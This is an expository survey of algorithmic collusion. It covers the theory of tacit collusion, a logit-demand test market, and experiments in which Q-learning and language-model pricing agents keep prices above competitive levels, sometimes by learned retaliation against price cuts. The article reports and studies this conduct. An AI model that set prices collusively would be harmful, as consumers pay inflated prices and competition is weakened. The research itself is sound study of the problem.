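# Market structure and collusion among autonomous AI sellers: number of sellers, time horizon and price information

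## What collusion is and how it is measured in a test market

Collusion is conduct by which competing sellers keep their prices above the level that competition would produce. Economists have had a working theory of it since the 1960s, and much of the research since then has examined which features of a market help sellers collude, including the number of sellers, whether they know when their dealings will end, and how much they see of one another's prices. For most of that time people set the prices, but software now sets many of them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite research finding that by 2015 more than a third of the vendors behind some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing. More recently, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools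 built on generative AI, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. If two such programs charge more than competitors would, and nobody told them to, are they colluding, and to what degree?

### Two sellers who could each undercut the other

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives a very simple example in which two firms can each charge a low price or a high one. If both charge the low price, each earns 2. If both charge the high price, each earns 4. If they charge different prices, the firm with the low price earns 6 and the other earns 1.

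A firm earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other firm does. It earns 6 instead of 4 if the other charges the high price, and 2 instead of 1 if the other charges the low price. So if the firms meet only once, both charge the low price and earn 2 each, although they would earn 4 each if both charged the high price. The low price here is the *competitive price* (economists call it the one-shot Nash price), at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. The high price is the *joint-monopoly price*, which maximises the sellers' combined profit.

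Now let the firms meet every week with no end in sight. Economists call this a repeated game, and what it adds is that each firm can make next week's price depend on what happened this week. Suppose both follow a simple rule: charge the high price as long as everyone has done so, and after any price cut go back to the competitive price for good. Whether a cut is worth it then depends on how much a firm cares about later profit. The *discount factor* expresses this as a weight from 0 to 1 on next period's profit relative to this period's. At a discount factor of 0.95, holding the high price forever is worth 4 / (1 − 0.95) = 80. Cutting brings 6 this week and 2 in every week after, which comes to 6 + 0.95 × 2 / (1 − 0.95) = 44. The firm holds. At a discount factor of 0.3 the same sums give 5.7 for holding and 6.9 for cutting, and the firm cuts. (The break-even point, or critical discount factor,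 is one half in this example.)

*Tacit collusion* means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message, because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, sets two conditions for this retaliation. It must cost the price-cutter enough to deter the cut, and the other sellers must find it in their own interest to carry it out. A return to the competitive price meets the second condition, since when all sellers charge that price, none gains by changing its own. Harrington illustrates the idea with a punishment that lasts one week, after which both firms go back to the high price. With the profits above, this punishment just fails the first condition, because the cut gains 2 now and costs 2 next week, and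 any firm with a discount factor below 1 would accept that trade.

Charging the low price forever is also a stable outcome of the repeated game. As Ivaldi and colleagues concede, economic theory identifies the outcomes that sellers could sustain but does not predict which of them a given industry will reach. Finding that out requires experiments or data from real markets.

### Cartels, and prices that are high by mistake

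A cartel can use the same rewards and punishments, but its members arrive at them by talking to each other. Harrington describes a sequence in which communication leads to collusion and collusion leads to high prices, and points out that American law, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, targets the communication. High prices are legal, and so is a mutual understanding reached without communication. Stephen Breyer, as an appeals judge, thought this undesirable but close to unavoidable, because a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors will react. Harrington concludes that collusion by pricing programs acting on their own is lawful under current US law. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) examines the corresponding gap in Article 101 of the EU treaty.

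Prices can also be high without collusion, for example because of a government price floor. A more difficult case for AI sellers is a program that has learned badly. Calvano and colleagues point to an early experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning programs chose how much to produce and held back output, which raises prices. The programs held back even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to the future. A seller with no memory cannot punish anyone, so fear of retaliation probably did not keep those prices up.

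One way to tell whether a high price is a mistake or rests on retaliation is to force a price cut. Calvano and colleagues let two programs settle on their prices, forced one to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both go back to pricing as they had learned to. The cut should make money if the high price is a mistake, but if the price rests on retaliation, the rival should cut too and wipe out the gain. In their main experiment, the rival's response made the cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. When they also took away the programs' memory, profits dropped to roughly the competitive level.

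Some researchers use a broader definition. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion as any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed them to, though they also look for signs of retaliation. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) applies the term to prices above the one-shot Nash level. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that high prices harm consumers regardless of the reasoning behind them, and that nobody can reliably read a language model's reasoning. The point about harm is hard to dispute, but the stricter definition is useful for judging whether high prices will last. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop programs that grossly fail to maximise profit, so a price that is high by mistake should not last. Firms have no such reason to change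 their software when expected retaliation keeps the price high.

### The test market

To measure collusion, an experimenter has to know the competitive and joint-monopoly prices. Nobody knows these in a real market, but in a simulated one they follow from the demand formula. Much of the research on AI sellers uses the same formula, which Calvano and colleagues took from empirical work on real industries.

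Two kinds of AI seller have traded in this market. A *Q-learning seller* is a program that uses trial and error to build a table of how profitable each price is in each situation. A *language-model seller* is a large language model that receives its goal in words, reads the market history and sets a price.

There are N sellers with one product each. In every period all of them set their prices at the same moment, and each buyer then picks one product or buys nothing. The share of buyers who choose seller i is

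q_i = exp((a − p_i)/μ) / (Σ_j exp((a − p_j)/μ) + exp(a_0/μ))

Here p_i is the seller's price and a is the quality of the product, which is the same for all sellers. The term with a_0 represents the outside option of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different the products seem to buyers. When μ is close to zero, buyers treat the products as identical, and a seller can take the whole market with the slightest price cut. Economists call this formula *logit demand*. The standard values are a = 2, a_0 = 0, μ = 0.25 and a unit cost of c = 1.

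The competitive price comes from asking when a single seller has no reason to move. Call its share s. If it raises its price by a tiny amount, it collects that amount from each of its s buyers, but it also loses buyers at the rate s(1 − s)/μ, and every lost buyer costs it the margin p − c. The two effects cancel when s = (p − c) × s(1 − s)/μ, which rearranges to

p = c + μ/(1 − s)

For the joint-monopoly price, let all N sellers raise their prices together. Buyers now have no reason to switch from one seller to another and can escape only by not buying. Each seller therefore loses buyers at the slower rate s(1 − Ns)/μ, and the same step gives

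p = c + μ/(1 − Ns)

The share on the right-hand side depends on the price, so a computer generally has to solve both equations numerically, but the case of three sellers all charging 2.00 can be worked out by hand. Price then equals quality, so each product is exactly as attractive as buying nothing. A quarter of the buyers choose each seller, and the remaining quarter buy nothing. This gives 1 − Ns = 0.25 and a markup of 0.25/0.25 = 1, which confirms that the joint-monopoly price is 2.00.

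| Sellers | Competitive price | Joint-monopoly price | Profit per seller at the competitive price | Profit per seller at the joint-monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.223 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 0.120 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 0.081 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 1.312 | 2.097 | 0.062 | 0.169 |

The four-seller prices match those of Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, who ran language-model sellers in a market of that size.

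As in Harrington's example, each seller is tempted to undercut the other. If both charge 1.92, each earns about 0.34. If one cuts its price to 1.66, the most profitable cut, it earns 0.41 for that period and its rival earns 0.20, less than the rival would earn under ordinary competition.

The table shows that the two benchmark prices move apart as the number of sellers grows. Each seller's share s gets smaller, so 1 − s gets closer to 1 and the competitive markup shrinks towards μ, or 0.25. The joint-monopoly price rises because each new seller brings a new product. More buyers find something they like, fewer leave without buying at any given price, and sellers acting as one can charge more. By contrast, in the textbook market with identical products, the competitive price equals cost whenever there are two or more sellers, and the monopoly price does not depend on the number of sellers.

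Price alone is not enough to compare markets of different sizes. A price of 1.47 is the competitive price in a market with two sellers, but in a market with five it is a fifth of the way from that market's competitive price to its joint-monopoly price. Keppo and colleagues ran markets with two to five language-model sellers and measured all of them against 1.47, which makes their larger markets look more competitive than they were.

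### The two indices

The *collusion index* places the sellers' profit on a scale between the two benchmarks:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 is competition and 1 is full collusion. The *price index* is the same ratio with prices in place of profits.

The price index and the collusion index can differ quite a lot for the same outcome. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two patient language-model sellers settled at an average price of 1.80. The price index is (1.80 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473), or 0.72. If both sellers charge exactly 1.80, each serves about 41 percent of the buyers and earns 0.327, and the collusion index is (0.327 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or 0.91. Keppo and colleagues report the result as 22 percent above the competitive price; full collusion would be 31 percent above it.

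The gap arises because profit hardly changes with price near the joint-monopoly price. The last few cents of an increase up to that price add almost nothing to sellers' profit, though buyers still pay them. Profit also falls little when prices go slightly above it. Some of the GPT-4 sellers that Fish and colleagues tested charged more than the joint-monopoly price, and their group still made close to the maximum profit.

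Above the joint-monopoly price, profit falls, and the collusion index falls with it. With four sellers, any common price above about 2.71 earns less than competition would, so the index turns negative. Lee found this in markets with four copies of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. Their average price was 2.62, well above the joint-monopoly price of 2.05, and they had a price index of 1.78 and a collusion index of −0.15. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices had drifted far above the joint-monopoly level, though the collusion index alone would make these markets look fiercely competitive. In two other runs, prices had sunk below cost, which also lowers the index. In another set of runs, four copies of a small Gemini model sometimes kept charging 3.00, the price they had all happened to post in the first period. At that price, the demand formula gives a price index of 2.3 and a collusion index of about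 −0.4.

Q-learning sellers in the baseline version of the test market cannot make this error, because they choose from a fixed list of 15 prices that stops just above the joint-monopoly price. At the highest price, about 1.97, the collusion index is still 0.99. The list causes a smaller distortion at low prices because it omits the exact competitive price. Q-learning sellers who settle on the nearest price above it score about 0.12, so for them an index that low is not a sign of collusion. Language-model sellers can choose almost any price. Lee allowed prices up to 5.00, and for these sellers a low index means little unless the price is also known.

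## How AI sellers arrive at high prices

The two kinds of AI seller reach high prices in different ways. A Q-learning seller starts with no information about markets and learns over hundreds of thousands of periods. A language-model seller already has whatever information about competition its training text contained, and in the experiments below it usually settles on a price within a few hundred periods.

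### The Q-learning seller

Most later work starts from the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which two Q-learning sellers compete. Each seller keeps a table with a row for each *state*, which is the pair of prices the two sellers charged last period, and a column for each price it can charge next. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and choosing the best available price in every later period.

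After each period the seller corrects a single cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next state)

The learning rate α sets how far one new observation moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. In the main experiment α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.93 last period, and one now cuts its price to 1.66. The value of that move in its table is 6.50. (For scale, joint-monopoly profit forever is worth about 6.7 and competitive profit forever about 4.5.) The cut earns 0.41 this period and leads to a new state, in which this seller's last price was 1.66 and its rival's was 1.93. Suppose the highest value in that state's row is 5.80. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 5.80), or 6.41. The estimate drops even though the cut made money this period, because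 the new state has a low value. One reason for a low value is that the rival has tended to respond to cuts with low prices of its own, so the table can come to reflect a threat that nobody programmed.

A seller that always picked the highest cell in its row would never test the others, so it sets some prices at random. The probability of a random price in period t is e^(−βt), with β = 0.000004. This probability starts at 1, falls to 37 percent after 250,000 periods, and is below 2 percent after a million. Random choice alone gives each cell about 20 visits.

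Learning is slow partly because the seller corrects only one cell at a time, and partly because its rival is also experimenting, so what the seller learned earlier about a price may no longer hold. Calvano and colleagues treated a pair as finished when neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. At a setting in the middle of the range they tried, this took 850,000 periods on average, or about 19 months for two shops that repriced once a minute.

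The 1,000 trained pairs reached an average collusion index of 0.85. The index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across different learning rates and speeds at which exploration fades. In just over a quarter of the pairs, both sellers settled on the same constant price. In another 37 percent, the prices were constant but unequal. In the rest, prices cycled, mostly over two periods.

### After a forced price cut

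The forced price cut described earlier is the main evidence that retaliation sustains these prices. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival charged about 1.54 in the period after the cut, whether the cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The seller forced to cut its price lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit on average.

Calvano and colleagues thought the sellers were punishing price cuts, rather than just drifting back to their usual prices after a disturbance. After a small cut, both sellers went below the cut price before recovering, which simple drift would be unlikely to produce. The seller that had made the cut also kept its price down once it was free to choose again, although its rival's last price had still been high. Across the settings they studied, harsher punishment went with higher profit.

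They also checked whether either seller could have done better against the other's final strategy. In about half of the pairs neither could, at least in the states the pair actually visited, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2 percent. They concluded that even a very clever opponent would find little to exploit in a fully trained seller, a conclusion that later researchers have disputed more than any other.

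### The language-model seller

A language-model seller sets its price from a written prompt rather than a table. In Fish and colleagues' design, the model retains nothing between calls, so each period begins with a new prompt. The prompt contains the seller's goal, its unit cost and a price it should not exceed. It also lists both sellers' prices and the seller's own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, and includes notes, headed plans and insights, that the model wrote for itself in the previous period. The model then explains its reasoning, updates the notes and names a price. The prompt omits the demand formula and the fact that the competitor is a computer program.

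The main experiment used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which had done best in a trial with a single seller. It compared two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the seller "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included the line "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Each prompt was tested in 21 runs of 300 periods, and both sellers in a run received the same prompt.

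Over the last 50 periods, prices under the second prompt averaged 1.689, a price index of 0.48. Prices were markedly higher under the first prompt, which was the one given to the sellers mentioned earlier that charged more than the joint-monopoly price. The extra information in the second prompt does not explain the gap, because models given the first prompt consistently answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked them whether a lower price usually sells more.

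In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, set to reason at length. The average price was 1.79, for a price index of 0.70. The average profit was 27.2 per hundred buyers, for a collusion index of only 0.43. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 would earn about 32.5, so prices must have varied a good deal, either between runs or between the two sellers. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, but the result does not show that it is better at doing so than GPT-4.

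To find out why these sellers do not undercut each other, Fish and colleagues first looked at the sellers' notes. Of some 88,000 sentences of plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all of them as something to avoid, and about 60 percent of those came from the first prompt. Such a small number could mean very little, so they also tested whether a note about price wars affects prices. They returned a run to an early period, replaced the seller's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the model set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9 percent of the distance from the competitive price to the joint-monopoly price. The effect was larger under the second prompt (0.058) than under the first (0.020), where prices were already high.

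Although deleting a model's notes could itself change its price, the content of the replacement text mattered. When Fish and colleagues replaced the notes with sentences that recommended undercutting, prices fell by 0.038.

There is better evidence that text about price wars keeps these sellers from cutting prices than that a cut would start a war. After the first hundred periods, a seller under the first prompt charged about 1 cent less when its rival had charged 10 cents less the period before. Under the second prompt, it charged 0.2 cents less. Fish and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, and the direction is right, but the responses are small. In the earlier example, a seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for a single period gains about 0.07. If its rival responds at the higher of the two rates, the rival's price drops by less than 3 cents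 and then recovers. The seller that made the cut loses about 0.03 in all from this response, so the cut is still profitable. However, these rates come from ordinary price movements, and a sudden deep cut might provoke a harsher response.

### The design used to vary market conditions

Keppo and colleagues built a similar market to change one condition at a time, such as the number of sellers or the information each has. Their standard seller is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download and run. Its prompt includes the unit cost, a discount factor (normally 0.95), up to 100 periods of history and the plan the model wrote last time. As in the other design, the model has to work out demand from experience. In a trial with no competitor, it set a price within 1 percent of the monopoly price.

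Each condition has ten runs of at most 1,000 periods. A run stops early if the sellers' prices stay within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods in a row. With two patient sellers, every run stopped early, after 195 periods on average, at the price of 1.80 given earlier, which is 22 percent above the competitive price. In one typical run, a seller opened at 5.00 and moved between 2.50 and 2.00 for a while, and both sellers then settled near 1.79 after about 75 periods. Price wars often come up in the sellers' written reasons here too. When the prompt set the discount factor to zero, so that only current profit counted, the price was 1.47, the competitive level.

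Ten runs is a small sample, though a full run can take two or three days of computing and the results within each condition are close together. The stopping rule is a bigger limitation. A run ends once two sellers have charged nearly the same price for a while, so it doesn't show whether that price would have lasted or how a forced cut would have affected it. The rule is also fairly loose, since 5 percent of a 1.80 price is 9 cents, a fifth of the gap between the two benchmark prices.

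### High prices without threats

Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that the seemingly collusive prices of Q-learning sellers come from imperfect exploration, not sophistication. On this view, the sellers have never discovered that undercutting pays. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) supports the possibility with a proof. For any number of sellers and any finite list of prices, it gives conditions under which Q-learning sellers get stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting, and a minimum probability that this happens.

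Banchio and Mantegazza found a different cause, the rule that a seller corrects only the cell it has just used. Their sellers have no memory, so each keeps just two estimates, one for a high price and one for a low price. In Harrington's example from the previous section, two low prices earn 2 each and two high prices earn 4 each. While both sellers charge the low price, their estimate of it falls towards 2, but their estimate of the high price doesn't change because they aren't using it. Eventually the estimate for the low price falls below the one for the high price, and both sellers switch. Then one of them tries the low price, earns 6, and raises its estimate of the low price again. The sellers can go back and forth indefinitely, keeping the average price well above the competitive one without threatening each other. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*.

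The obvious remedy is to correct every estimate after every period, including those for prices the seller did not charge. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that Banchio and Mantegazza proved this prevents collusion in their setting. However, the program then needs information about demand to calculate what it would have earned at other prices.

Much simpler programs can also arrive at high prices. Many firms estimate a demand curve from past sales and then choose the most profitable price. If the estimate leaves out competitors, and their prices happen to move with the firm's own, few buyers switch, so demand looks less sensitive to price than it is and the program charges too much. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions under which such sellers settle above the competitive price without punishing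 each other. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) mentions another route, from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2025), in which high prices arise between sellers whose programs make no explicit threats.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied to the earlier of these objections by separating *genuine* collusion, which rests on punishment, from *spurious* collusion, in which sellers merely miss a chance to earn more. They accept that the spurious kind exists and trace it largely to one method of exploration. Instead of having the seller experiment at random, some researchers start its table with estimates that are far too high. Each price the seller tries then earns less than estimated, so it moves on to another, until the estimates have come down to realistic levels.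 This exploration can stop too early.

The comparison of random exploration with inflated starting estimates used a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers willing to pay up to 2. Sellers without memory should end up pricing just above cost. Those that explored randomly settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price that covers cost, but those that started with inflated estimates settled far higher. The same difference appeared when sellers had memory but gave almost no weight to the future. Patient sellers with memory and random exploration earned more than 80 percent of the joint-monopoly profit, and they were the only ones that punished a rival forced to cut its price.

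The randomly exploring sellers did not keep their prices high when they stopped valuing future profits, which is good evidence that bad exploration does not fully explain high prices. But this argument relies on the forced-cut test to identify punishment, and the newest objection is to that test.

### Does the forced-cut test detect punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the original two-seller market and then switched learning off. As in earlier experiments, when one seller was forced to cut its price for one period, its rival lowered its price in nearly all pairs, and prices then recovered. The cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs.

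When one seller was forced to raise its price to the joint-monopoly level, its rival responded much as it would to a price cut, dropping its own price from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51. Prices then recovered. Epivent and Lambin had already noticed that Q-learning sellers react to price rises as if they were cuts. In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues called this reaction puzzling but still counted it as genuine collusion, because grim trigger, the standard theoretical rule of permanent punishment, also treats any departure from the agreed price as a breach.

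Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have a simpler explanation. Once learning is off, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, and in 89 percent of pairs every state eventually leads to the same place. In those pairs, prices return after a cut because they would return after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found the same pattern in 92 percent of their pairs in 2020 and took it as a sign of robust cooperation, because an arrangement that could not recover from a disturbance would never have survived the many random experiments during training. Both explanations fit the pattern. The test between them should be whether the response makes undercutting unprofitable.

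The rival's response makes a single-period price cut unprofitable, but most sellers could still gain by following the best possible plan against the rival's fixed pricing table. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed that plan exactly for every seller and found that it would raise discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already doing as well as they could. The sellers also did badly against a rival programmed to cooperate until someone undercut it and then punish forever. Within four periods, 77 percent of them undercut this rival, and they never got the high price back.

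These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2020 finding that half of the pairs were playing best responses. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the results differ because the earlier check considered only one price change at a time, while theirs allows a whole new strategy. The training method also affects the result. Their pairs stopped after a fixed two million periods, with regular restarts. When they trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the available gain shrank to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to generalize from, but a gain of that size would still matter to a real firm.

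These sellers are probably best described as retaliating in a way that stops simple price cuts but not clever ones. This behavior meets part of the usual definition of tacit collusion. It also makes the high price less stable than the 2020 results suggested, because a firm that switched to better software could profit from undercutting.

### Whether it could happen outside the laboratory

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) object that Q-learning sellers take so long to learn collusive strategies that a firm has no reason to care. At a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 periods away counts only 0.6 percent as much as profit today, and the learning takes several hundred thousand periods. The firms must also start at the same moment with the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and must keep using that algorithm even though the first alternative pricing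 rule the researchers tried earns more. Den Boer and colleagues suggest that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate this closely.

A firm could avoid the wait by training its seller in a simulation first, but the seller would then face a competitor it had not trained with. What sellers learned in training worked mainly with the partner they had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from separate training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In the 2020 study, where sellers kept learning after they were rematched, the collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and partly recovered over tens of thousands of further periods.

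There are two replies to the objection that Q-learning is too slow. First, in 2023 Calvano and colleagues pointed to work by Frick on programs that learn a pricing rule directly, together with an estimate of its value, and reach genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning. Second, language-model sellers need no training in the market. They also have no table, so the objections about unvisited cells and one-at-a-time updates do not apply to them. However, researchers lack the detailed evidence on retaliation for language models that they can read off a Q-learning seller's table.

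### Why the cause of a high price matters

Some market conditions are expected to limit collusion by making punishment harder. If sellers cannot see one another's prices, they notice a price cut late or not at all. If everyone knows which period is the last, a cut in that period cannot be punished. Either condition should lower prices that are held up by the threat of retaliation, but if prices are high because of a fault in learning, there is no punishment to weaken. For example, Banchio and Mantegazza's memoryless sellers never use a rival's price, so hiding it from them would change nothing.

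Varying the discount factor has given the clearest test so far of whether retaliation keeps prices high. In the 2023 experiment, sellers that explored at random lowered their prices when future profits no longer counted, but sellers with inflated starting estimates did not. The language models tested by Keppo and colleagues also lowered their prices when they were short-sighted. That fits the retaliation explanation, although a model that has learned textbook economics might also respond to a discount factor of zero with the textbook price.

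A fall in price after another seller enters is weak evidence that sellers had been keeping prices high by punishing undercutting. An extra seller makes undercutting more tempting, but it also lowers the competitive price and, for Q-learning sellers, multiplies the number of cells in each seller's Q-table.

Punishment and biased learning can also both produce high prices in the same market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated AI traders in a financial market and found profits above the competitive level under a wide range of conditions. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored information, the traders used strategies in which a price movement triggered punishment. Under other conditions, the profits came from a bias in how the traders learned. A rule that made punishment impossible in such a market might therefore still leave profits high because of the learning bias.

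## Number of sellers in theory and among people

If the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, each additional seller should make collusion harder. Repeated-game theory gives a formula for how much harder, and it predicts that four or five patient sellers should collude almost as well as two. In experiments where people play the sellers, groups of more than two usually collude much less successfully than the formula predicts.

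### How patient sellers must be

Let π_C be a seller's profit per period when everyone charges the joint-monopoly price, and π_N its profit at the competitive price. Let π_D be its profit in the one period in which it undercuts rivals who still charge the joint-monopoly price. As in Harrington's example, any cut sends everyone back to the competitive price for good. With a discount factor of δ, holding the high price is worth π_C/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth π_D + δπ_N/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good when

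π_C/(1 − δ) ≥ π_D + δπ_N/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C)/(π_D − π_N)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. In Harrington's example it is (6 − 4)/(6 − 2), or one half.

The formula is simpler when all sellers offer identical goods, because π_N is then zero. If the sellers can together earn M at the monopoly price, each of the N sellers gets M/N by colluding, while a seller that cuts its price slightly takes nearly all of M. The critical discount factor is therefore (M − M/N)/M, which equals 1 − 1/N. *An Experimental Test of Tradeoffs between Discount Rates and Number of Firms* (Feinberg, Husted and Waskiewicz, 2017) expresses the same condition in terms of an interest rate r per period. Collusion can last if r(N − 1) is below 1, so two sellers can collude at any rate below 100 percent and five at any rate below 25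 percent. For shops that change their prices every week, realistic interest rates per period are far below both limits.

In the test market with logit demand, the products differ, so a seller that undercuts its rivals cannot capture the whole market. The table shows the most profitable price cut from the joint-monopoly price and the critical discount factor it implies.

| Sellers | Best undercutting price | Profit from undercutting | Critical discount factor, test market | Critical discount factor, identical goods |
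|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.412 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 0.374 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 0.355 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 0.343 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The threshold rises because the one-period gain from undercutting grows from 0.074 with two sellers to 0.174 with five. The gain grows because a colluding seller's share of the joint profit shrinks much faster than the profit from undercutting. The punishment, a return to competition, hardly changes and costs each seller between 0.11 and 0.13 per period at all four market sizes.

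The number of sellers matters even less in the textbook market where sellers choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. With identical goods and a straight-line demand curve, the critical discount factor rises only from 0.53 for two sellers to 0.64 for five.

The AI sellers described so far usually had a discount factor of 0.95, far above all these thresholds. With identical goods, the threshold reaches 0.95 only when there are twenty sellers. So if collusion among such sellers collapses when a fourth or fifth one enters, impatience cannot be the reason, as long as everyone sees a price cut by the next period.

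### Doubt about the other sellers

The formula tests whether a seller should hold the high price if all its rivals do. A seller in a real market doesn't know whether they will. It may want to collude but still cut its price because it suspects a rival is about to. Economists call this doubt *strategic uncertainty*, and it grows with the number of rivals even when all sellers are patient.

A small calculation shows how quickly it grows. Take the market with identical goods, and suppose a seller believes that each rival will start with the high price with probability q and will otherwise undercut, independently of the others. If every rival holds, a seller that also holds earns M/N in every period. If even one rival cuts, it earns nothing, now or later. A seller that cuts takes M this period, or an equal share of M if other sellers cut too, and earns nothing afterwards. Holding is at least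 as good as cutting when

q^(N−1)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1)

If the seller is sure its rivals will hold the high price, so that q = 1, this reduces to the earlier condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/N. At a discount factor of 0.95, a seller with one rival should hold the high price if it thinks there is at least a 5 percent chance that the rival will. The minimum chance for each rival rises to 26 percent with two rivals, 44 percent with three and 58 percent with four.

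These percentages depend on the assumption that a single price cut ends the high price forever. If sellers were more forgiving, trying a high price would be less risky. But collusion requires every rival to go along, and at least one is more likely to have doubts when there are four rivals than when there is only one. This would explain why five patient sellers might fail to collude even though they could in theory.

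### Experiments of ordinary length

Economists have tested the effect of seller numbers by paying people to run simulated firms. Most of these experiments have a fixed last period. People often collude in them even though strict theory predicts no collusion when the last period is fixed, whatever the number of sellers.

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001; journal version 2004) reports the best-known experiment on seller numbers. Groups of two, three, four and five people chose how much to produce and faced the same rivals for 25 periods. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (Horstmann, 2016) later calculated collusion indices for this and many similar experiments. The index averaged 0.60 for pairs, 0.00 for groups of three, 0.07 for groups of four and −0.27 for groups of five. A negative index here means that sellers produced more than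 the one-shot Nash output, and in some of the larger groups output was so high that the price fell nearly to cost. There were only six to eight markets of each size, so the small rise from three to four sellers is probably noise.

Retaliation cannot fully explain why larger groups collude less. In an experiment by Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000), people set prices for identical goods over ten periods, and the experimenters reshuffled the rivals after every period. A seller who cut its price would meet different rivals next time, so nobody could punish it. Pairs still had a collusion index of 0.26, which dropped to 0.07 with three sellers and 0.08 with four. In such a market, the seller with the lowest price makes all the sales, and somebody is more likely to set a low price when there are more rivals. People who try a high price, hoping others will do the same, therefore get discouraged faster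 in larger groups.

Orzen (2007), in *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies*, directly compared sellers facing reshuffled rivals with sellers facing fixed ones, in a market where theory predicts that competitive prices rise with the number of sellers. Some buyers in this market do not respond to price, while the rest look for the cheapest offer. With more rivals, each seller is less likely to win the buyers who compare prices and has more reason to charge the others a high price.

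With reshuffled rivals, prices followed this unusual prediction. With fixed rivals, pairs charged substantially more than they did under reshuffling and groups of four charged about the same, so the predicted effect disappeared. Towards the end, pairs were charging more than groups of four. The experiment therefore supports the rule that more sellers means less collusion, although the paper's title suggests an exception. The unusual effect concerns the competitive price, and only pairs used repeated contact with the same rivals to raise prices.

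The table gives the collusion index for these experiments and two others. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), the sellers offered identical goods. The figures from that study are for sellers who could not exchange messages, since messages raised profits at every group size. The last two rows are from Horstmann's own experiment.

| Experiment | Sellers choose | Rivals | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 4 sellers |
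|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huck and colleagues | output | fixed | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Dufwenberg and Gneezy | price | reshuffled | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Orzen | price | reshuffled | 0.11 | – | −0.01 |
| Orzen | price | fixed | 0.35 | – | −0.03 |
| Fonseca and Normann | price | fixed | 0.50 | – | 0.06 |
| Horstmann | price | fixed | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Horstmann | output | fixed | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

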